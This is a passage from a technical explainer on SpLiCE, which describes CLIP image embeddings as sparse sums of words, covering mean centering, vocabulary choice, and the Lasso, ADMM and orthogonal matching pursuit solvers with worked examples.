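The choice of mean matters more when the images are not everyday photographs. For example, two medical scans might have embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Subtracting a COCO mean of (0, 0.8) and rescaling to unit length gives (1, 0) and about (0.97, −0.24), which have a cosine similarity of 0.97. Subtracting the scans' own mean, (0.7, 0.7), gives two vectors that point in exactly opposite directions. Two scans are an extreme case, but subtracting a larger collection's own mean also spreads its embeddings apart, to a lesser degree.

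With the COCO mean, every scan would tend to get words for what separates scans from photographs, such as "radiology". Those words help identify the kind of image, but they use up the few words available for comparing patients. Subtracting a mean taken from the scans would remove most of them and leave more words for the differences between scans.

*On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this concern. It found that medical embeddings are more tightly concentrated than those of natural images, and that the average embeddings of medical images and texts remain apart. This gap was smaller in models trained on medical data than in general-purpose ones. The paper measured embeddings rather than word lists, so it doesn't show how much worse SpLiCE's descriptions of scans would be.

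Embeddings that cluster tightly around their mean are a problem even when the right mean is subtracted. If the mean embedding of a set of scans had a length of 0.9, subtracting it from a scan's unit-length embedding would typically leave a vector of length about 0.44. Rescaling that vector to unit length would enlarge it 2.3 times, along with any irrelevant variation it contained.

Liang and colleagues provide some evidence on whether an offset from COCO carries over to other pictures. They used the gap vector measured on COCO to shift CLIP's embeddings for FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every racial group, for instance from 15.7% to 13.7% for faces labelled White, and barely changed accuracy. So the COCO offset affects faces consistently, but this doesn't show that it is the best offset for them.

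The best gap between the average image and the average text depended on the dataset. Widening the gap raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.1% to 90.8%, while narrowing it raised accuracy on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, from 54.1% to 56.5%. These experiments moved images and texts along the line between their averages and didn't replace SpLiCE's image mean, but they still suggest that a single COCO correction won't suit every kind of image equally well.

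Computing a new mean is easy because it requires no labels or captions. *TextME* (2026), a method for connecting new kinds of data to language models, estimates a separate mean for each modality from unpaired samples. Someone using SpLiCE on scans could likewise compute a mean from the scans and compare the resulting word lists with those from the COCO mean. Words that appear only with the COCO mean probably describe the scan collection as a whole.

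### What equal averages leave unfixed

Bhalla and colleagues found that, after centering, the average similarity was about zero between images, between captions, and between images and captions. They took this to mean that the modalities were aligned, but the result follows almost automatically from subtracting the averages. When two sets of vectors both average to zero, the dot products between them also average to zero, and rescaling the vectors changes this only slightly. The average similarity between centered photographs and centered random noise would therefore also be about zero.

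A better test is whether an image lies close to its own caption. Bhalla and colleagues mention that, even after centering, matching COCO images and captions are less similar on average than a word and its negation, which puts the average similarity of matching pairs below 0.61.

One reason is that images and texts vary in different ways. If image embeddings varied only from left to right and text embeddings only up and down, both could have an average of zero and still lie along different lines. CLIP's case is less extreme, but Levi and Gilboa found that image and caption embeddings form two separate ellipsoid shells. Each shell is wider in some directions than in others and is tilted, meaning that the entries of its embeddings vary together. Subtracting the mean moves a shell to the origin without changing its shape or tilt.

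Schrodi and colleagues found that the entries responsible for most of the gap vary a lot within one modality and hardly at all in the other. If images vary along a direction where words barely do, the variation can only be reproduced with large weights, which SpLiCE's fitting procedure penalizes.

Schrodi and colleagues also ranked classes by similarity, once using image embeddings and once using text embeddings, and counted how many pairs of classes changed order. On CIFAR-10, 34% of pairs did. On CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet, about 50% did, which is what unrelated rankings would give. This measure probably overstates the disagreement, because it counts the order of two distant classes as much as that of two close ones. Still, subtracting one vector from all image embeddings leaves the distances between them unchanged, so it can't make their neighbourhoods match those of the words.

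Subtraction alone can't fix these mismatches. Whitening makes the spread equal in every direction, and a learned rotation can turn one group to match the orientation of the other. Gordon and colleagues use whitening as part of canonical correlation analysis.

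## Choosing the vocabulary

A decomposition can only contain words from the vocabulary. SpLiCE also centers the word vectors by subtracting their average, so adding or removing many words shifts every vector in the dictionary a little.

### How SpLiCE builds its list

Bhalla and colleagues took their words from the captions of LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The first version of SpLiCE left out captions flagged as NSFW ("not safe for work", mostly sexual content) and kept the 10,000 most common single words. The final version keeps 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases, and adds two rules against redundancy. It drops any entry whose embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with another entry's, and any phrase whose embedding nearly equals the average of its two words' embeddings.

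Ranking words by frequency requires no expert and no particular task. It also favours words that CLIP's text network probably saw often in training, so their embeddings should be more reliable than those of rare words. However, the cutoff excludes the names of uncommon species, tools and diseases.

The NSFW filter keeps crude words out of descriptions of ordinary pictures. It may also leave explicit pictures without accurate words, so anyone searching a dataset for such pictures should probably restore the filtered words.

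The 0.9 rule removes near-synonyms, which would otherwise compete for the same weight. Applying it before centering removes more synonyms than applying it afterwards, but also removes some antonyms. The drop in similarity after centering implies that about two thirds of a word embedding's squared length is common to all words. If so, a similarity of 0.9 before centering corresponds to about 0.7 afterwards. Before centering, the 71 antonym pairs have an average similarity of 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.11. If the values are roughly normally distributed, about one pair in twenty exceeds 0.9 and would lose a word, compared with almost none after centering.

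The rule about phrases is meant to remove those that a sum of their words could replace. If the embedding of "red car" were the average of the embeddings of "red" and "car", a description could use the two words instead, although it would then need two entries rather than one. A phrase like "hot dog" should stay in the vocabulary because its meaning is not a mixture of its parts. The rule may remove fewer phrases than one would expect, since Trager and colleagues found that the average of two words' actual embeddings is usually a poor match for the phrase.

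Many vocabulary entries still mean nearly the same thing. Peirone and colleagues clustered the embeddings of a LAION vocabulary and got 120 groups, with a median of about 110 entries each. One group has 83 entries about kitchens, including "kitchen", "kitchen design", "small kitchen" and "kitchen pantry". Another contains "staring", "gazing", "observing" and "admiring". Despite this overlap, the groups are too broad for one word to replace each of them.

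### Brand names and substitutes

The vocabulary is drawn from web captions, so it reflects the language of shops, photo sites and forums. For ImageNet's "face powder" class, the fifth most common word in SpLiCE's decompositions is "benefit". Benefit is a cosmetics brand whose name appears in the photographs. Peirone and colleagues found "casio g" among the top entries for digital clocks, digital watches, cassette players and oscilloscopes. The phrase is presumably "Casio G-Shock", a line of watches, cut off by the two-word limit. It seems to represent digital displays in general.

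When the vocabulary has no word for something, the fit uses the closest available words. This can work well. Bhalla and colleagues report that decompositions of dalmatian images consist of words for dogs and for black and white spots, so a reader could guess the breed. In the analysis by Peirone and colleagues, the top entries for oscilloscopes are less helpful: "ultrasound", "heartbeat", "synthesis" and "casio g". Although an oscilloscope's trace resembles a heart monitor's, a reader who saw only this list would probably think of a hospital.

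A decomposition doesn't show which words are substitutes for words missing from the vocabulary. The simplest precaution is to check whether the vocabulary contains the expected word. If "oscilloscope" is missing from the vocabulary, it can't appear in a decomposition, whether or not CLIP recognized an oscilloscope in the image.

Bhalla and colleagues blame this kind of gap for SpLiCE's weaker accuracy on ImageNet, where many classes are animal species or breeds that a few common words can't easily describe. Their example is "boston bull", a dog better known as the Boston terrier. Allowing two-word phrases helps with such names only if they appear often enough in captions to be included in the vocabulary, and it can't help with four-word names like "West Highland white terrier".

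### Why most of the words are nouns

Bhalla and colleagues sorted the words in their decompositions by part of speech and found that SpLiCE chooses adjectives and verbs less often than nouns and gives them smaller weights. Part of the reason may be that captions mostly name things, so the vocabulary contains more nouns. Bhalla and colleagues' explanation is that a noun can already include the meaning of an adjective, as "lemon" includes "yellow".

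An earlier experiment provides an independent test of this idea. In *When are Lemons Purple?*, Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022) placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side and had CLIP complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with one of five colours. CLIP was almost always right when the picture showed a single object. With two objects, its accuracy fell below chance because it chose the other object's colour about 80% of the time, such as purple for a lemon next to an eggplant.

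Their explanation is that the word "lemon" already accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour. That leaves the eggplant unexplained, and "purple" accounts for it better than "yellow" does. To test this, they generated pictures of fruits and vegetables in unnatural colours. When a red lemon is next to a green eggplant, "lemon" no longer accounts for either colour, so CLIP should choose red and green about equally often, and it did.

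This fits the "lemon" explanation well, though the experiment compared whole sentences with images and did not decompose any embeddings. It also suggests a direct test of SpLiCE, which should mostly omit "yellow" from decompositions of ordinary lemons but include "red" for red ones. Yamada and colleagues found the same pattern for parts of objects, such as a plant's leaves or a camera's lens, so a decomposition may omit typical parts as well as typical colours. A noun in a decomposition is therefore weak evidence about any particular property of the pictured object, since "lemon" suggests yellow even when the lemon in the picture is another colour.

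### How much the size and source matter

Bhalla and colleagues built a second vocabulary from COCO captions and compared it with the LAION one on CIFAR-100, using the 5,000 or 10,000 most common words from each. The two 10,000-word lists gave almost identical zero-shot accuracy and almost identical cosine similarity between reconstructions and original embeddings. The 5,000-word lists matched the 10,000-word lists in cosine similarity but had lower accuracy.

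Cosine similarity may not reflect the loss of words that matter for classification. The agreement between COCO and LAION is reassuring but not surprising, because the classes in CIFAR-100 are everyday things that any large set of captions will mention. This agreement also doesn't show that the two vocabularies give the same descriptions.

Peirone and colleagues made a similar comparison with GRACE, which learns how to weight the words instead of solving a separate problem for each image. They compared a vocabulary of 15,000 entries from LAION with one of 18,490 entries from machine-written captions of ImageNet images. On ImageNet, accuracy was 47.4% with the LAION vocabulary and 48.0% with the caption vocabulary. On a set of food photographs, it was 61.6% and 62.7%. They conclude that GRACE is robust to the choice of vocabulary. On a set of 102 kinds of flowers, however, accuracy was 25.1%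 with the LAION vocabulary and 32.1% with the caption vocabulary. This difference nearly vanished in a variant of GRACE that also used captions in training, so the words alone may not explain it, although one would expect the source of the vocabulary to matter most for fine distinctions between species.

They also tested much smaller vocabularies on first-person and everyday videos. Their full list has 2,139 verbs and nouns, the most frequent quarter of those in a set of video captions. They calculated that 343 independent directions account for 90% of the word embeddings' total squared length, and 79 account for 50%. They then pruned the list to 343 or 79 words by selecting one word at a time, always the one that the words already selected explained least. This rule is stronger than SpLiCE's, which only compares entries two at a time and checks each phrase against its own two words.

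Of the remaining two lists, one has 700 entries from an existing taxonomy that merges related words, so that "mop", "dust" and "scrub" all become "clean". The other has 414 entries that GPT-5.4 wrote when asked for everything likely to appear in videos of human activities.

| Vocabulary | Entries | Correlation with human ratings of video similarity | Accuracy at picking the right clip out of five |
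| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full list | 2,139 | 0.563 | 82.1% |
| Taxonomy | 700 | 0.510 | 81.4% |
| Written by GPT-5.4 | 414 | 0.523 | 80.3% |
| Pruned, 90% | 343 | 0.514 | not reported |
| Pruned, 50% | 79 | 0.421 | not reported |

Peirone and colleagues conclude that a few well-chosen words are enough. Their results support this for 343 words but hardly for 79, where the correlation with human ratings fell by a quarter. They also report that the 50 largest weights make up at least 99% of the total weight with the pruned lists, compared with 73% with the full list. That share measures how concentrated the weights are, not how well they describe the video. With 79 words, the top 50 would hold 63% of the weight even if all the weights were equal.

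The three lists of 343 to 700 words have nearly the same correlation, between 0.51 and 0.52, although an algorithm produced one, annotators another and a language model the third. For this task, the number of words seems to have mattered more than how they were chosen. The results may not apply to SpLiCE, because GRACE, unlike SpLiCE, can adapt to a poor vocabulary during training.

### Putting the class names in the list

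Bhalla and colleagues tried adding ImageNet's class names to the dictionary so that it would cover the dataset's species. Accuracy rose considerably, but this is much weaker evidence for word decompositions than it seems.

If the vocabulary includes the class name "boston bull", the fit can put most of its weight on that entry. The reconstruction will then point towards the right answer, but it preserves CLIP's label because the vocabulary contains that label. In the extreme case, the vocabulary would contain only class names and each decomposition would have one word. Accuracy would be close to CLIP's own, but the decompositions would explain nothing.

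How much it matters that the vocabulary includes class names depends on the purpose. For tagging photographs, the breed's name is the best word, so there is no reason to leave it out. But explaining why CLIP labeled a photo "boston bull" by citing the entry "boston bull" is circular. Accuracy measured with the class names included also doesn't test whether *ordinary* words preserve the information in CLIP's embeddings.

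The same problem can arise without anyone adding class names. CIFAR-100's classes include common words such as "snake", "turtle" and "lizard", which are probably in a list of the 10,000 most frequent words. SpLiCE's good results on CIFAR-100 may therefore depend partly on having the class names in the vocabulary. ImageNet is a harder test because its class names are rarer. The 5,000-word lists may also have been less accurate because they left out some of the class names. Removing the class names and their close synonyms from the vocabulary would show how much they contribute.

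### Lists written for one task

The concept lists that language models generate for concept bottleneck models are much shorter than SpLiCE's vocabulary. Yamaguchi, Nishida and colleagues (2025) compared such a list with general ones in *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method finds the 2,048 phrases most similar to an image, then fits a sparse sum of them. They measured accuracy on ImageNet, where ordinary CLIP scored 61.9%, and used a separate model, SigLIP, to score how well the top ten phrases matched each image.

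| Source of the vocabulary | Entries | Accuracy | Match with the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, from the ImageNet class names | 4,000 | 59.2% | 0.541 |
| Flickr30K captions | 45,000 | 61.5% | 0.554 |
| CC3M captions | 186,000 | 62.4% | 0.590 |
| Four caption datasets combined | 5.12 million | 62.7% | 0.650 |

The general vocabularies did better than the list GPT-3 wrote specifically for ImageNet, but they were also at least eleven times larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the words and how much from their number. Going from 186,000 phrases to 5.12 million added only 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. The match with the image kept improving, as expected when the method can choose from millions of increasingly specific phrases.

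These figures provide little evidence about short descriptions, because Yamaguchi and colleagues set the penalty so that more than 10% of the 2,048 candidates kept a nonzero weight, or over 200 phrases per image. They also allowed negative weights. For a West Highland white terrier wearing clothes, the largest weight was a negative one on "maltese dog terrier", followed by positive weights on "beige blanket coat" and "white wheaten dog". CLIP's label was still correct, but a description would not normally begin with a breed the dog isn't. Removing phrases too similar to the class names is optional in their method, so the larger vocabularies may also have included more near-copies of the answers.

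A list written for one task also limits what can be discovered, because its author has to guess which features will matter and the decomposition can't reveal any others. The GPT-5.4 list for videos is a compromise, since it covers a whole domain instead of a particular set of classes.

### A vocabulary for pathology

Medicine needs this kind of compromise because web captions rarely mention what a pathologist looks for under a microscope. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built a vocabulary of 989 terms and used it with SpLiCE's optimization to explain how classifiers tell types of cancer apart. They extracted noun phrases from the captions in Quilt-1M, a set of about a million captioned pathology images taken largely from teaching videos, then merged variants and near-duplicates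 and kept the most frequent terms. They also replaced the COCO image mean with one computed from about 200,000 pieces of tissue images.

Unlike Bhalla and colleagues, they deliberately excluded the answers from the vocabulary. They used a language model to remove diagnoses such as "carcinoma" and "lymphoma" and keep visible features such as "signet ring cell". The distinction is not always clear, since one type of carcinoma is named after signet ring cells, but a description of visible features can tell a pathologist something that the diagnosis alone would not.

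For each class, GPT-5.2 turned the weighted terms into a short description and compared it with a reference that a pathologist had checked. The score, F1, combines the share of the description's claims that were correct with the share of the reference's features that the description included. F1 averaged 0.50 over eleven classes, compared with 0.09 for randomly chosen terms. A vocabulary of 97 terms did significantly worse than one of 989, but one of 3,346 did no better than the 989.

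Missing terms in the vocabulary limited the results. When Lazard and colleagues added the features from the references that the vocabulary lacked, F1 rose by 5 points on average, and by 22 points for one type of liver cancer. Classes with more missing terms tended to gain more. This experiment also puts answers among the permitted words, so the gain is not a fair estimate of what a better vocabulary would achieve in practice. But it shows that the method can often pick out the right terms when they are available, and that more text from the same source is a poor way to supply them.

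A drawback of a vocabulary that covers all organs is that descriptions can include features that don't belong in the organ under study. This was the most common error a pathologist found in the descriptions. Some of these errors seem to come from the embeddings. "Clear nucleus" and "corp rond" (a kind of abnormal skin cell) mean different things, but their embeddings are nearly identical, so the fit has almost no basis for choosing between them. A rule like SpLiCE's 0.9 cutoff would delete one of the two and use the other for both. The choice of model mattered more than the tested changes to the vocabulary. With the same 989 terms, F1 was 0.50 with one pathology version of CLIP but only 0.27 and 0.22 with two other pathology models, although all three classified the slides well.

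## Solving for a few nonnegative weights

Given the dictionary C and a centered image embedding z, the remaining task is to find the weights. The choice of method affects which words appear and how long the computation takes.

### From the fewest words to a solvable problem

Bhalla and colleagues start from an ideal version of the problem, which is to find the nonnegative weights w with the fewest nonzero entries for which the cosine similarity between Cw and z is at least 1 − ε, for a small ε. Minimizing the number of nonzero entries makes this very hard. A vocabulary of 15,000 entries has about 10³⁵ different sets of ten words, and no known shortcut works for every dictionary. A closely related problem, finding the fewest words that rebuild a vector exactly, is NP-hard, as Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal note in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with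 Applications to Explainable AI*.

The usual way out is to penalize the sum of the weights, ‖w‖₁, instead of their number. The goal becomes to maximize

cos(z, Cw) − λ‖w‖₁,

where λ is the price of one unit of weight. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, so this is the same as minimizing ‖Cw/‖Cw‖ − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁.

This version has a loophole. Multiplying every weight by 0.001 leaves the direction of Cw unchanged but cuts the penalty to a thousandth, so the penalty has no real effect. SpLiCE closes the loophole by no longer dividing Cw by its length:

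minimize ‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ‖w‖₁, with every entry of w at least 0.

This is the nonnegative Lasso. Tiny weights no longer help, because they leave Cw far from z. The problem is also convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the last step as a further relaxation, but it doesn't change which mix of words is best once the loophole is closed. Let T be a mix's total weight when its sum has length 1, and let c be its cosine similarity with the image. The best length for the sum is c − λT, which makes the Lasso objective 1 − (c − λT)². Minimizing the objective therefore selects the mix with the largest c − λT, provided that some mix makes this positive. The reconstruction has length c − λT, which is less than 1, so it is rescaled to length 1 afterwards.

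The main compromise is using T instead of the number of words. A single word has T = 1, while ten equally weighted, mutually perpendicular words have T = √10, or about 3.2. But two equally weighted words with a cosine similarity of 0.9 have T = 1.03, so adding a near-synonym barely increases T, whereas adding any word increases the count by one. This is probably partly why "cat" and "tabby cat" can appear in the same decomposition.

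### Why some weights are exactly zero

Suppose the dictionary has one word, whose similarity to the image is s. The objective is then w² − 2sw + 1 + 2λw, which is smallest at w = s − λ if s > λ, and at w = 0 otherwise. Increasing w from 0 initially reduces the squared error at a rate of 2s and raises the penalty at a rate of 2λ, so it lowers the objective only if s > λ.

A penalty on the square of the weight, λw², would instead give w = s/(1 + λ). This weight is smaller than s but never zero for a word with positive similarity, because a squared penalty barely increases as the weight rises from zero.

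With many words, the same comparison applies to the residual r = z − Cw, the part of the image embedding that the current sum leaves unexplained. At the solution:

- a word with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly λ with the residual;
- a word with zero weight has a dot product of at most λ with the residual.

This dot product is called the word's correlation with the residual in the literature. If a used word's correlation were above λ, raising its weight would improve the objective, and if it were below λ, lowering its weight would. Because the problem is convex, any weights that satisfy both conditions are a solution, so a solver's output is easy to check.

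The earlier picture of a cat and a sink shows how this works. Without the third entry, which was zero for the image, the image is (0.8, 0.6), "cat" is (1, 0) and "sink" is (0, 1). We then add the phrase "bathing cat" with the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The similarities to the image are 0.80 for "cat", 0.96 for "bathing cat" and 0.60 for "sink".

| λ | Weights (cat, bathing cat, sink) | Residual | Correlations with the residual | Cosine with the image |
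| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| just above 0 | 0.35, 0.75, 0 | about (0, 0) | about 0 for all three | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.225, 0.625, 0 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 0.6 | 0, 0.36, 0 | (0.584, 0.312) | 0.584, 0.60, 0.312 | 0.96 |

At λ = 0.2, "sink" gets no weight even though its similarity to the image is three times λ. "Bathing cat" already accounts for most of what "sink" has in common with the image, and the correlation of "sink" with the residual is only 0.10, below the threshold of λ. Lowering λ doesn't change this, because the correlation is always λ/2 while "bathing cat" and "cat" both have weight. "Cat" drops out once λ reaches 0.56, and all the weights are zero from 0.96 upwards.

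The penalty also changes the proportions between the words. While the weights of "cat" and "bathing cat" are both positive, each falls by 0.625 per unit of λ. The weight of "cat" is therefore 47% of that of "bathing cat" when λ is close to zero, 36% at λ = 0.2 and zero at λ = 0.56. Rescaling the reconstruction restores its length but not these proportions, so a SpLiCE decomposition understates the minor words. Refitting the selected words without a penalty would remove this bias. In the example, it would return the weights at λ = 0.2 from 0.225 and 0.625 to 0.35 and 0.75.

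### The case for nonnegative weights

An ordinary Lasso gives a word a negative weight if the word's correlation with the residual would otherwise fall below −λ. SpLiCE keeps that word's weight at zero, however negative the correlation, and fits the embedding using only positive weights on other words.

Besides being hard to read, negative weights are a poor way to express opposites, because CLIP doesn't give antonyms opposite vectors. Bhalla and colleagues' figures come from 71 antonym pairs in MIT-States, and from the words in their dictionary paired with the same words after "not":

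| Pair | Before centering | After centering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word and antonym | 0.72 ± 0.11 | 0.14 ± 0.22 |
| Word and "not" plus the word | 0.87 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.05 |

After centering, the vectors of antonyms have an average cosine similarity of 0.14, which makes them close to perpendicular. Exact opposites would have a similarity of −1, about five standard deviations below that average. A negative weight on a word would therefore typically move the reconstruction slightly away from the word's antonym.

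The figures for "not" suggest that adding negated phrases to the vocabulary wouldn't work either, because "not cat" would remain close to "cat".

This is good evidence about how CLIP embeds words, but weaker evidence about how it embeds images. The test didn't check whether, for example, photographs of ripe and unripe fruit lie on opposite sides of the average photograph. If they do, a negative weight on "ripe" could still be informative about an image.

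In practice, negative weights often describe things that are missing from almost every picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues allow them, and their decomposition of a tiger photograph has a positive weight on "black and white striped fur" and negative weights on "salty flavor" and "witch". It's true that the photograph shows no witch, but a reader learns little from this. (Bhalla and colleagues also ran SpLiCE with negative weights, which brought the reconstructions only marginally closer to the original embeddings.)

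With nonnegative weights, a decomposition can't directly express absence. Centered embeddings describe how an image differs from the average COCO photograph, and an image can differ by having less of something, such as a street without people. SpLiCE can only convey this by giving positive weight to a word like "empty" or "deserted", and few things have a word for their absence; there is no everyday word for a bathroom without a toilet, for example.

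A zero weight doesn't show that an object is absent from the image. Even if the vocabulary has the right word, the sparsity penalty λ may be too high, or another term may already account for the object, as "bathing cat" does for the sink.

### Solving it with scikit-learn

Bhalla and colleagues used *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*, the Lasso solver from the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, with the option that prevents negative weights. According to its documentation, the solver uses coordinate descent, which sets each word's weight in turn to its best value given the current values of the others. Each update uses the one-word rule, w = max(0, s − λ), but s is now the word's similarity to the part of the image that the other words leave unexplained.

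In the example with λ = 0.2, if all weights start at zero, the first pass gives "cat" 0.6, "bathing cat" 0.4 and "sink" 0.08. "Sink" gets some weight because "bathing cat" doesn't have enough yet. The second pass gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.016, and the third gives 0.312, 0.56 and 0, so a word that enters early can drop out again. The weights of "cat" and "bathing cat" then settle at 0.225 and 0.625.

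Anyone reproducing SpLiCE with this solver has to convert the penalty. The objective in scikit-learn is

(1/2n)‖z − Cw‖² + α‖w‖₁,

where n is the number of samples. Here the "samples" are the entries of the embedding, so n is 512. Multiplying by 2n gives SpLiCE's objective with λ = 512α.

Bhalla and colleagues report a penalty of around 0.2 to 0.3 for most datasets, which gave 5 to 20 words per image. This penalty must be either λ or the whole coefficient 2λ, which corresponds to an α between about 0.0002 and 0.0006. It can't be α itself, because an α of 0.2 would mean a λ of about 102, and since no cosine similarity exceeds 1, every weight would be zero.

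Another problem with the solver's defaults is that scikit-learn fits a constant and adds it to all 512 entries of the reconstruction unless the user sets `fit_intercept` to false. SpLiCE's objective has no such constant, which would act as an extra dictionary vector with no word attached and an unpenalized weight of either sign. SpLiCE's centering doesn't force the constant to zero, because it subtracts the average of many embeddings rather than the average of each embedding's entries.

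Gordon and colleagues solve the same kind of problem, but with weights that can be positive or negative, using the Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm (ISTA). ISTA moves all the weights at once, taking a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error. It then moves every weight closer to zero by a fixed amount, and sets any weight that would cross zero to exactly zero.

### Solving many images at once with ADMM

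To decompose whole datasets, Bhalla and colleagues wrote a solver that handles many images at once on a graphics processor. It uses the Alternating Direction Method of Multipliers (ADMM), which splits a hard problem into two easy ones and makes their solutions agree.

The squared error is easy to minimize alone, and so is the penalty combined with the constraint that no weight is negative. ADMM therefore keeps two copies of the weights, w for the error and v for the penalty, and requires w = v. A third list, u, accumulates the differences between them. A positive number ρ (rho) sets how strongly the method pulls the copies together.

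The first step in each round minimizes ‖Cw − z‖² + (ρ/2)‖w − v + u‖² over w. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2Cᵀ(Cw − z) + ρ(w − v + u) = 0, and therefore

w ← (2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹ (2Cᵀz + ρ(v − u)),

where I is the identity matrix.

The next step minimizes 2λ‖v‖₁ + (ρ/2)‖w − v + u‖² over nonnegative v. Each entry of v is now a separate one-word problem, with the solution

v ← max(0, w + u − 2λ/ρ).

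Finally, u ← u + w − v records the remaining disagreement.

The matrix in the first step depends on the dictionary but not on the image, so one inverse serves an entire dataset. It has 15,000 rows and columns, but a standard identity reduces the work to inverting a 512 × 512 matrix:

(2CᵀC + ρI)⁻¹ = (1/ρ)(I − Cᵀ(CCᵀ + (ρ/2)I)⁻¹C).

After that, each round consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Bhalla and colleagues set ρ to 5 and processed 1,024 images at a time. They stopped when both the distance between w and v and ρ times the latest change in v were below 0.0001 for every image in the batch. This took fewer than 1,000 rounds. The word list should come from v, because weights that only approach zero in w are exactly zero in v.

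The updates printed in the SpLiCE paper differ from these. The formula for w has 2Cw where 2Cᵀz belongs, which must be a misprint because otherwise the result would not depend on the image. The formula for v subtracts λ/ρ instead of 2λ/ρ. This error is easier to miss because the solver would still return a sensible answer, but with half the intended penalty.

When ADMM has converged, each entry of u equals 2/ρ times the corresponding word's correlation with the residual. For a used word, it must also equal the amount subtracted in the formula for v. Subtracting 2λ/ρ therefore gives a correlation of λ, as the optimality rule requires, while subtracting the printed threshold, λ/ρ, gives λ/2. In the example with λ = 0.2, the printed threshold would lead to weights of 0.2875 and 0.6875 instead of 0.225 and 0.625.

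Bhalla and colleagues found that the two solvers gave about the same accuracy and cosine similarity on CIFAR-100. This is expected because both solve the same convex problem. But when comparing implementations, it is safer to match the number of words per image than to match λ.

### Choosing words one at a time

The Lasso controls the number of words only indirectly, and the same λ can give five words for one image and twenty for another. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) lets the user set the number directly. Starting with the whole image embedding as the residual, it repeats three steps:

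1. Select the word whose correlation with the residual is largest in absolute value.
2. Refit the weights of all the selected words by least squares, without a penalty.
3. Subtract the new sum from the image embedding to get the new residual.

OMP stops after a set number of words or when the residual is small enough. Because it refits the weights, it doesn't shrink them, and it leaves the residual perpendicular to every selected word, whereas in the Lasso each used word keeps a correlation of λ with the residual. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) uses this property for text. It applies OMP to the CLIP embedding of a target phrase with a dictionary of distracting words, then keeps the residual as a version of the target with no component along any selected distractor.

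Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a variant of OMP called IP-OMP, which they derived from Information Pursuit (IP), a strategy similar to the game of twenty questions. Each question in IP is the one whose answer is expected to be most informative given the answers so far. In their version, the unknown is the dot product of the image embedding with a random vector, and each answer is the dot product of one word's embedding with the same vector. They proved that this gives nearly the same selection rule as OMP, except that IP-OMP divides each word's correlation with the residual by the length of the part of the word's embedding that is perpendicular to the embeddings already selected. As a result, IP-OMP always selects the word that reduces the squared error most after refitting.

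*Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) notes that this derivation relies on simplifying assumptions, but that IP-OMP still outperformed models based on classical Information Pursuit on several benchmarks.

In simulations with random dictionaries, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that OMP and IP-OMP recovered the correct weights almost equally often. They also cite a theorem that, for any given set of words, IP-OMP recovers every sum of those words in the minimum number of steps if and only if OMP does. But they mention reports that IP-OMP does better when dictionary vectors are strongly correlated. CLIP's word vectors are much more correlated than random ones, so the two methods may differ more on CLIP than they did in the simulations.

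In the sink example, OMP and IP-OMP both select "bathing cat" first, with a weight of 0.96 and a residual of (0.224, −0.168), but they score the next word differently. The residual's correlation is 0.224 with "cat" and −0.168 with "sink", so OMP selects "cat" and reaches the exact solution of 0.35 "cat" plus 0.75 "bathing cat". IP-OMP scores "cat" and "sink" equally, because either would complete the fit. If it selected "sink", the result would be 1.33 "bathing cat" minus 0.47 "sink", so a word can have a negative weight even when the image is similar to it (the similarity to "sink" is 0.60).

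IP-OMP needs no training, but it isn't especially fast on large datasets. Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one GPU to select 50 words for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images (roughly 0.11 seconds per image), and about 6 hours to select 10 (roughly 0.02 seconds per image).

Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit avoids negative weights by changing the standard algorithm to select the word with the largest *positive* correlation and refit with nonnegative least squares. Gentile and colleagues used it as a baseline for describing the weights of CLIP's image network. They took the matrix that determines what information each attention head passes on, split it into its main directions with a singular value decomposition, and described each direction as a sum of words.

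This method reconstructed the directions well, but the words it selected often didn't belong together, according to a language model that rated each list from 1 to 5. Listing the most similar words instead produced coherent lists but poor reconstructions, which hardly improved with more words.

Gentile and colleagues therefore added a bonus of adjustable size for words that resemble those already selected. Setting the bonus to zero gives the plain method. With the bonus, one direction was described by "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants", "comedy duos" and "two credit cards", which together clearly mean "two".

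A bonus like this makes sense for a direction inside the network that may well have a single meaning. It makes less sense for photographs, which often contain unrelated things. For example, once "cat" and "tabby cat" have been chosen, the bonus would favour "kitten" over "sink".

OMP can also select a wrong word early, and it never removes a word once selected, although later refitting can change the word's weight. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) tested how often this matters, using synthetic data with known answers. They arranged 3,280 concept vectors in 50 dimensions into a tree and generated each signal from the vectors along one path from the root to a leaf. Plain OMP recovered these vectors less accurately than a version that descends the tree one level at a time and keeps several candidate paths in case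 the leading one is wrong.

The result was the same on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, where the correct answer was a path through a hierarchy of categories. The comparison favours the new method, which uses the fact that the answer must be a path. It also doesn't include the Lasso, and the dictionary consists of differences between average image embeddings rather than words. Still, it shows that OMP can pick the wrong concepts even when a short, correct description exists.

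### When several word lists fit

The image of the cat and the sink has two exact descriptions with two phrases each:

- 0.8 "cat" plus 0.6 "sink";
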